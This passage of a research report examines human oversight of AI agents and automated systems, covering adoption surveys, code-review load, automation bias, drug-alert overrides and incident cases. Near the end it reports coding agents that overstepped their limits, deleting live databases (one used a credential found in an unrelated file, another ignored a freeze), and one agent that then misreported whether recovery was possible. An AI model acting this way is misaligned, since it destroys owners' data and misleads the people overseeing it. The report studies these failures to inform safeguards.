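Official surveys have much larger samples but ask about AI in general rather than agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed cites a US Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of just over 21% for the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function.

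Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed more detailed answers from about 117,000 businesses, around 10% of those asked. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to assist with existing tasks. Among firms that had used AI to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. The paper also reports that AI had led to job cuts at only 2% of firms.

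These results may not be strong support for adviser use, because assisting with a task can mean several things. If an agent answers routine emails by itself and leaves the difficult ones to staff, the firm could fairly say that AI assists its customer service. The survey also counts an employee who asks a chatbot to improve a letter. Writing and editing were by far the most common uses of generative AI among workers.

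Among firms that use AI, the most common functions for it were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common. Most of the evidence on overrides and ERP comes from those three functions, so companies have barely begun to use agents in the work where they have the longest experience with software that recommends decisions.

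Consultancy forecasts are weaker evidence than any of these surveys. Gartner expects up to 40% of enterprise applications to include specialised agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. This is little evidence of how much autonomy agents will have, because an application can include an agent that only makes suggestions. Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, which would be unsurprising given how many expert systems fell out of use.

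### Code review when output doubles

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. This gives companies a record of who checked what, much like an override log. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

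The company reached the goal in ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
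| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had about 310. People commented on roughly 65 of these, up from 39, so the amount of detailed review rose even though its share fell. The number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This study provides some of the best evidence so far for the prediction that reviewers intervene less as their workload grows. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Better code could also explain the increase in these approvals, since the company gained access to several new models during the study. However, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments than the same developers' other pull requests in the same month,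 after adjusting for size. Reviewers evidently didn't find AI-written code easier to approve, so overload is the more likely explanation.

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Automated review may have caught the mistakes that people would have caught, or human comments may rarely have prevented this kind of mistake. He and colleagues interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It supports little more than that, because developers reverse a change only if they notice the problem, and code that is hard to maintain can cause trouble years later.

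Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time limit rose to a peak of near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by having more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically after AI review. It was moving from adviser use towards exception handling, largely because reviewers couldn't keep pace.

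The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and an explicit target, so most firms will probably change more slowly. But public programming projects show some of the same tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

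That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of very productive contributors caused it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before they used agents. The heaviest adopters seem to have been people whose work already got little review, and it got even less review after they adopted agents.

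### Approving the result instead of each step

A company that stops approving an agent's individual actions may still review the finished work. Anthropic gives several customer examples, which it presumably chose because they went well. At Adobe, a team responsible for pricing and promotional pages in more than 90 countries has an agent build and check them, then send the completed changes to engineers for review. Nuro's research agents run overnight and deliver pull requests by morning. Nobody at either company approves each command, but if the changes wait for an engineer's approval, this is still adviser use.

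The growth of automatic approval in Claude Code is therefore weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because developers may now do much of their checking at the pull request instead of at each command. That later check could also weaken, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, and it comes too late if a command has already deleted something important.

Automatic checks can also increase control. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers tired of permission requests were turning the checks off altogether. Since mid-May 2026, the automated check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. This one central decision changed everyone's working habits, as the British drug company's change to SAP did.

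Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who decides how closely to supervise Claude by considering who would suffer from a mistake. He uses auto mode for all of his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf, he approves each review himself before it goes out. A foolish comment to a colleague would be embarrassing and harder to undo than a bad line in his own unfinished code.

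*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that firms relax approval requirements only as agents prove reliable. The teams that checked random samples of high-confidence output were collecting evidence of that reliability. A company that relaxes approval because its reviewers have fallen behind may end up with the same arrangement without knowing the agents' error rate.

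### Arrangements by type of work

These studies are too small and too concentrated in software to show what most companies do, but they suggest which arrangement is typical of each kind of work.

| Work | Closest arrangement | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Commands during a coding session | Exception handling, increasingly | Actions that an automated check keeps blocking |
| Code for live products | Adviser use, with some exception handling | Finished changes, though not always closely |
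| Prototypes and demonstrations | Autonomous use | Whether the result works |
| Repairs to live computer systems | Adviser use | Each recommended repair |
| Insurance approvals | Exception handling | Low-confidence cases and a random sample |
| Safety-regulated engineering | Adviser use | The output, sometimes with two reviewers |
| Monitoring, alerts and reminders | Autonomous use | Little or nothing beforehand |

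The last row is based on Anthropic's API data, in which Claude scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading is an exception, scoring 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

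The pattern broadly fits the prediction that firms first give agents autonomy where errors do little harm, can be reversed and are quickly measured. A rival explanation is that firms hand over whatever agents do best. Programming offers a rough test because agents write code for prototypes, ordinary products and safety-regulated systems. People review the code more closely when mistakes would do more harm, which favours the first explanation. The test is imperfect because agents may not be equally good at all three kinds of code. Practitioners reported that agents did worse with proprietary code and specialised hardware, which may be more common in regulated industries.

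## Studies of reviewers who miss errors or add them

Reviewing agents' riskiest work most closely doesn't tell a firm whether the reviews help. Reviewers can pass bad output, and they can also spoil good output, as planners did when they moved forecasts in the wrong direction. The wholesaler's reviewer catches 60% of bad orders and spoils 4% of good ones. At a 2% error rate, 20 of 1,000 orders start out wrong. The reviewer fixes 12 of them and spoils about 39 others, so 47 orders are wrong after review. Errors still cost the firm slightly less than they would without review, because a spoiled order costs $50 and a missed one costs $200. But if the firm records only "100% human reviewed", it can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss or add.

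### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it adequately, or to miss what the system fails to flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map.

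Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
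| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is that group's total minus the other two rows.) Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

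The aid still raised the overall score by five points. But a student who always followed it would have scored 88, so human supervision added less than one correct response in 100. The students caught about 47% of the aid's failures but mishandled about 6% of the events it got right, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

Too much trust in the aid only partly explains the errors. On average, the students thought 82% of its instructions were correct, but 94% were. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

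The participants were students earning course credit, and few firms would keep an aid that failed on 12% of events. A more reliable aid would fail less often but give people less reason to look at the gauges, so they might catch a smaller share of its failures.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that weren't there. A company that asks its reviewers what they checked could likewise get sincere but wrong answers.

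### Why monitoring gets harder

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the remaining human work harder. Operators who used to control a process now watch a computer do it and take over when something goes wrong. With less practice, their skills fade, and they learn less about how the process behaves, because people learn that mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Meanwhile, the situations that need a person become more unusual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

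Bainbridge wrote, citing experiments on vigilance, that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator may not be able to check a computer's decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A planner is in much the same position when reviewing an order that an AI agent prepared using 50 suppliers' prices.

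Unlike a plant operator, an order reviewer doesn't have to watch a screen for long periods when little happens, because each order arrives separately and needs a response. The argument about skill still applies. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. The wholesaler could have its planners work out some orders from scratch. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, which is a problem for a firm that bought an agent to save on staff.

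### Drug alerts in hospitals

Drug alerts are the best-measured case of people responding to software at work. When a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy, the hospital's software displays a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. This partly reverses the roles in reviewing an agent's work, because the software is checking the doctor. But the doctor must still decide whether each alert deserves attention, as a programmer does with an agent's permission requests.

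*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies. In those studies, doctors and other prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists or physicians later examined many of the overrides and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
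| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3–57% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

A high override rate can therefore reflect good or bad decisions. Patients with a recorded allergy have often taken the drug before without harm, so doctors are usually right to override allergy alerts. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and only 85 of the 289 overrides sampled were appropriate. All five studies in the review that looked at harm to patients found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

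The range of 0–95% for drug interactions is too wide to reflect doctors' behaviour alone. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, but each study used its own criteria, and some criteria were probably much stricter than others. A firm that compares its reviewers with those at another company could have the same problem.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 drug alerts at one hospital and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher among all alerts. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant alerts.

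In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians to test two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left too little variation to study, so the clearest results concern reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell when reminders about the same patient were repeated.

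The number of patients or visits had no detectable effect, and acceptance of new reminders didn't decline over time. Whether busy reviewers intervene less may therefore depend on what keeps them busy. Several interruptions in one case may impair review more than a long list of cases. This evidence is observational, and clinicians who see more patients may simply work longer hours.

Cutting the number of alerts can help. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The rate at which patients received those combinations fell by 12%, after adjustment for differences between patients and units. Four of the units had not used such alerts before, so part of the effect may come from adding relevant alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones. The result still favours a few relevant warnings over none or many. For agents,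 it supports requiring approval for a wire transfer but not for every file the agent opens.

### Reviews in name only

Some reviewers spend too little time on each case to read anything. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the treatment with the diagnosis and flagged mismatches, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

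At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, or more than 40 doctors working full time for those two months. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor examined the claim. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to deny them. The software made these denials cheap enough to be worthwhile, but only if the doctors' review cost almost nothing.

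Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence. It said the process covered about 50 low-cost procedures and took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. It also said that most claims reviewed through PxDx were paid automatically, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of the company's claims. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

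The timing suggests that the doctors could hardly have caught wrong denials, though most of the denials may have been correct if the matching rules were sound. Cigna was also unlikely to learn of mistakes from patients, since it expected only 5% of them to appeal. One patient who did appeal won seven months after his blood test, when an outside doctor found that the test had been medically necessary.

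Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the court had to accept the patients' account of how PxDx worked. It also found that three patients couldn't sue over PxDx, because the software had never handled their claims. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) refers to a trial date in November 2027, so the facts remain in dispute.

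### People checking current AI systems

People who take time to check an AI agent's work can still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident.

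Many of the reviewers did check, but they ran generic checks that wouldn't expose the particular defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Someone testing an ordering program might confirm that it runs and prints a sensible total without trying an order large enough to trigger a faulty discount. Telling this person to be more careful may only lead to more of the same checks.

A better explanation of what the agent did doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully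 more accurate. The time saved is useful, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it leads a firm to rely more on the review.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI safety research, suggests why the remaining errors may be hard to see. If developers train a model on people's approval, they reward work that looks correct, including work with flaws that people overlook. This is an argument, not an experimental result. It applies less to work with an objective test, such as code that must return the right number.

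Long, polished documents were already hard to check before AI began writing them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. If experts reviewing a paper in their own field catch about 30% of major errors, the 60% catch rate assumed for the wholesaler's reviewer may be too high for documents longer than a purchase order.

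*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people should supervise agents while they work, because checking finished output is unreliable. This could catch an error before it spreads, but Bainbridge's point about attention is a reason to doubt that it would work, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents run. Supervision at a few chosen points, such as before an agent contacts a supplier, would require less attention.

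Dhanorkar and colleagues also point out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Participants checking unfamiliar work for an hour may do worse than employees who know the business. Or they may do better, because they know someone is watching and haven't approved 200 similar outputs that week. The experiments are better evidence of how people miss errors than of how many they would miss in a particular office.

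### Green's case against oversight rules

A rule that requires human review could make a bad system look safe if people are poor at catching its errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 40 such policies. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm, because a person was supposed to be checking.

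Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review and approve the justification. A company has no equivalent of democratic approval, but its board or auditors could demand the same evidence.

Cigna's case partly supports Green. The company adopted its system more than a decade before ProPublica's report, and a former official said some executives had wondered whether it was legal until the legal department approved it. A doctor's signature seems to have made the process look compliant for years. But the requirement that a doctor decide also gave patients grounds to sue. Without it, they could have challenged individual denials, but attacking the process would have been harder. Green's objection applies less to a requirement that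 specifies what the reviewer must do, and that someone outside the company can enforce, than to one that asks only for "human oversight".

A firm may also be right to use a system that people oversee badly. The students in the flight simulator supervised the aid poorly but still did better with it than without it. Green's demand for evidence is strongest where the case for using a system depends on the reviewer, such as when a vendor concedes that its agent makes serious mistakes but promises that staff will catch them.

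### Remedies

Several obvious remedies have had little effect in tests. The first four rows of the table come from Skitka's second experiment, which tested 144 students in the same simulator.

| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering people to verify every instruction | Students | No significant effect |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | Students | No significant effect |
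| Adding a second crew member | Students | No significant effect |
| Training on automation bias | Students | Followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions instead of 3.84, but missed as many unannounced events |
| Making people accountable | Pilots | No significant effect |
| Short training courses | Peer reviewers | Modest improvement |
| Showing the agent's assumptions | Users of a computer agent | Faster, but no more accurate |

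A second reviewer is a popular safeguard, but in that study the second student also had arithmetic problems to do, and each student may have assumed that the other was watching. Adding AI reviewers can help less than expected because they can make the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that, for this reason, was worth only about two independent votes.

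Recorded reasons help only if somebody follows them up. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A hospital can check later whether the monitoring took place. If it doesn't, it knows only that the doctor selected "will monitor".

The case for limiting each reviewer's workload is less direct. Lijo's AI reviewers caught 32% of planted errors when they could look up one figure in a document, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. At those rates, nine lookups would catch about three errors if spread across nine faulty documents, but only one if all were used on the same document. This favours many quick checks over a few thorough ones, provided that quick checks don't spoil good work. People who rush may make more needless changes than software does, so a firm should test a limit on its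 own reviewers before adopting it.

Researchers use planted errors because they are a good way to measure reviewers. A firm can add known mistakes to the queue and remove any that a reviewer passes before they take effect. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. But 50 planted errors among 5,000 orders would raise the apparent error rate only from 2% to 3%. In Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions made fewer errors, so a little less trust might even help.

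### Data that distinguish useful review from ritual

A firm needs to measure both of the reviewer's possible mistakes, and the number of overrides measures neither. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes a similar point about alerts and recommends also tracking response times, reasons and later harm to patients. For the wholesaler, a useful set of records would be:

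| Record | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The agent's original order and the final one | How often and how much reviewers change orders |
| Planted errors caught and missed | The share of bad orders that reviewers catch |
| A recheck of changed orders | How often reviewers spoil good orders |
| A recheck of a random sample of unchanged orders | How many errors remain after review |
| Time spent on each order, changed or not | The cost of review, and reviews too short to be real |

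Rechecking the changed orders is the easiest place to start. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer changed 51 of 1,000 orders, and 39 of the changes did harm. Rechecking those 51 would take an afternoon and reveal the problem. The 949 unchanged orders contain only eight errors, so a random sample of 200 would turn up one or two, too few to judge how often the reviewer misses errors. Planting errors is a more efficient way to measure that. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%.

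Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. People tend to invent obvious mistakes, such as an order for 4,000 cases instead of 400, which makes reviewers' scores too high. Real errors that reached customers before anyone noticed make better tests.

A very short review time is good evidence that the review was a formality, but a long one is only weak evidence that the reviewer was careful. Managers who rely on reviewers' confidence are worse off than if they had no evidence, because people in both 2026 experiments could feel sure without being more accurate. Managers may also be satisfied by the wrong measure. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the clinicians who received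 it wanted it to change patients' care.

The score also has to count good work that reviewers reject. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, counts a failure when approved research contains a critical defect and treats stopping a flawed project as a success. That is reasonable for research, but a reviewer could avoid every counted failure by rejecting everything.

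Whoever does the recheck should work out the order without seeing the agent's or the reviewer's figure, because seeing either could introduce the same bias. Even then, the recheck can be wrong. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an AI agent and human auditors separately checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86%. A third check of the rest found mistakes on both sides. The wholesaler should therefore have someone settle the disagreements before it concludes that a reviewer has been making good orders worse.

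## Incident reports from systems that acted without review

Firms can plant errors to test reviewers, but not when a system acts without review. Much of what outsiders know about such a system's failures comes from incident reports. A good report can show what went wrong, in what order, and which safeguard would have stopped it, but it can't establish a failure rate because it doesn't include how often the same system worked.

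Failures also attract far more attention than routine success. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the broker's routing software normally handled about 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares. The software became famous for a failure that lasted 45 minutes one morning. If an agent does a million jobs and ruins ten, journalists may write ten stories about those ten and none about the rest. If firms then give it two million jobs, the number of stories will double even though the agent is no less reliable. Firms also keep some failures quiet, so a count of incidents can't show whether autonomous use fails more often than adviser use.

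### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a programme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on.

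Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the program that counted those shares and didn't retest Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the old code kept trading after it had filled each order. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

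Senior staff noticed the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but stopping the orders took 45 minutes. The positions were in an account that Knight used for several purposes, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

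A second technician could have prevented the loss by checking the eighth server. Staff also had a chance to prevent it that morning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

An automatic limit would have been more dependable than either. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. The screen staff used to monitor positions didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

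Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Ten months before the loss, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders. A firm can study an incident in detail and still be protected only against a repeat of it.

### A penny on Amazon

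RepricerExpress adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon automatically. On 12 December 2014, it sent Amazon wrong prices, and some goods went on sale for a penny. ChannelX (2014), a news site for online sellers, reports that the fault began at about 7pm and the company had a fix by 8pm, although one seller said the losses occurred over two hours. Reversing the prices that had already gone out took several more hours. The chief executive apologised and promised to investigate the cause but didn't say what it was.

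Losses depended heavily on who dispatched the goods. Sellers who packed their own orders could cancel them. One commented on the ChannelX article that they had spotted a sale at the wrong price by luck and quickly set their stock to zero. When sellers used Amazon's warehouses, nobody checked the price before the goods shipped, and Amazon told Fortune (2014) that it couldn't cancel orders it had already dispatched. Another reader posted a message from a seller who reported losing more than 10,000 items, worth £100,000, for under £100. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also put the losses at up to £100,000 for many small sellers.

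These are mostly sellers' own accounts, but the comparison is useful because both groups had the same fault on the same evening. The packers served as reviewers because they saw each order after the sale but before the goods left, when a mistake was still easy to reverse.

Sellers could also have set price limits. Amazon offered alerts for suspicious prices, which some sellers may have switched off. When readers later discussed an Amazon tool for setting minimum prices, one objected that entering a minimum for thousands of products would take weeks. A single rule for the whole catalogue, such as rejecting any price below half of the previous day's, would have stopped the penny sales.

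Repricing software can lose sellers money even when it works as designed. One reader described a radio caller who deliberately cut his own prices so that rivals' software would follow, then raised them again once the rivals had sold out at a low margin. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention the opposite mistake, in which algorithms that tracked competitors' prices priced a textbook at $23 million.

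### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, caused harm over years. It used data-matching and fixed rules, not AI. The government compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared, and recipients had to explain any difference online. If a recipient gave no acceptable explanation, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high.

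Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. If the employer's record covered the whole year, the system would assign them A$1,000 of income in each of 26 fortnights. They would appear to have been working during the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing, and the system would calculate that they owed money back.

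Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and asked employers for information to decide whether a debt existed, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection from the official inquiry by the campaign group Self Employed Australia. The new scheme aimed to remove staff from most cases. The inquiry found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the version that began in 2016, as quoted by AIhub (2023). Later versions involved staff more, according to BTW Media.

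Before the scheme reached full scale, officials had pilot results indicating that 60% of the planned cases would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A random sample of five cases would therefore have had a 99% chance of including at least one such debt. But managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews it completed and the money it saved, and inaccurate debts improved both figures as much as accurate ones.

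Frontline staff warned that the system was raising incorrect debts. When one of them spoke to a journalist in January 2017, the responsible minister dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes that didn't address the incorrect debts. The inquiry also found that two departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the inquiry into Robodebt found that the scheme's unfairness was apparent by the beginning of 2017. The response lists about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so roughly 81% took place after the problem was public. Political opponents of the governments that ran Robodebt issued the response, but its case counts come from an exhibit at the inquiry.

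According to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Ministers, senior officials and government lawyers could all have acted earlier.

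### Agents with too much access

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent to freeze all changes, but it still had access to the live data.

Fortune doesn't report how long Lemkin took to notice. The agent's replies then wrongly indicated that he couldn't restore the earlier version. He recovered the data himself, and later said he should have challenged the agent's statements. The agent had also produced an explanation in which it "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause because the same agent gave the wrong advice about recovery.

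*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes a similar but more damaging deletion in April 2026 at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

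PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, and Crane says he didn't know that it also allowed deletions. He noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but it was too late to prevent it. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct the rest from payment records and emails.

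Railway later recovered the database, according to the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He adds that users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

Early accounts of an incident can be wrong about its size. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and his customers were already working again from the old backup. Anyone who adds up losses from such entries could count data that the company got back.

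Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for a December 2025 disruption to a tool that its cloud customers use to track their spending. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, attributes a 13-hour outage to an agent that deleted and recreated a system. An employee called this and a second outage "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

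The two accounts agree on the facts relevant to oversight. In the Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees say the agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them. In both incidents, the engineers made changes without the approval from a second person that Amazon normally requires. Amazon says the engineer involved in the December incident had broader permissions than expected.

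An agent may be more likely than a person to misuse the same permissions, though Amazon is right that a person could. PocketOS's staff could presumably have found the credential too, and apparently none of them had used it to delete the database. Excess access that employees have had for years without harm can become dangerous when an agent tries one route after another to finish a task.

People can also believe a boundary is in place when it isn't. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had entered outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. A firm should therefore test an agent's limits by trying to exceed them. If the wholesaler's agent isn't supposed to place orders above $5,000, someone should have it attempt a $6,000 order with a dummy supplier.

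### Where oversight failed

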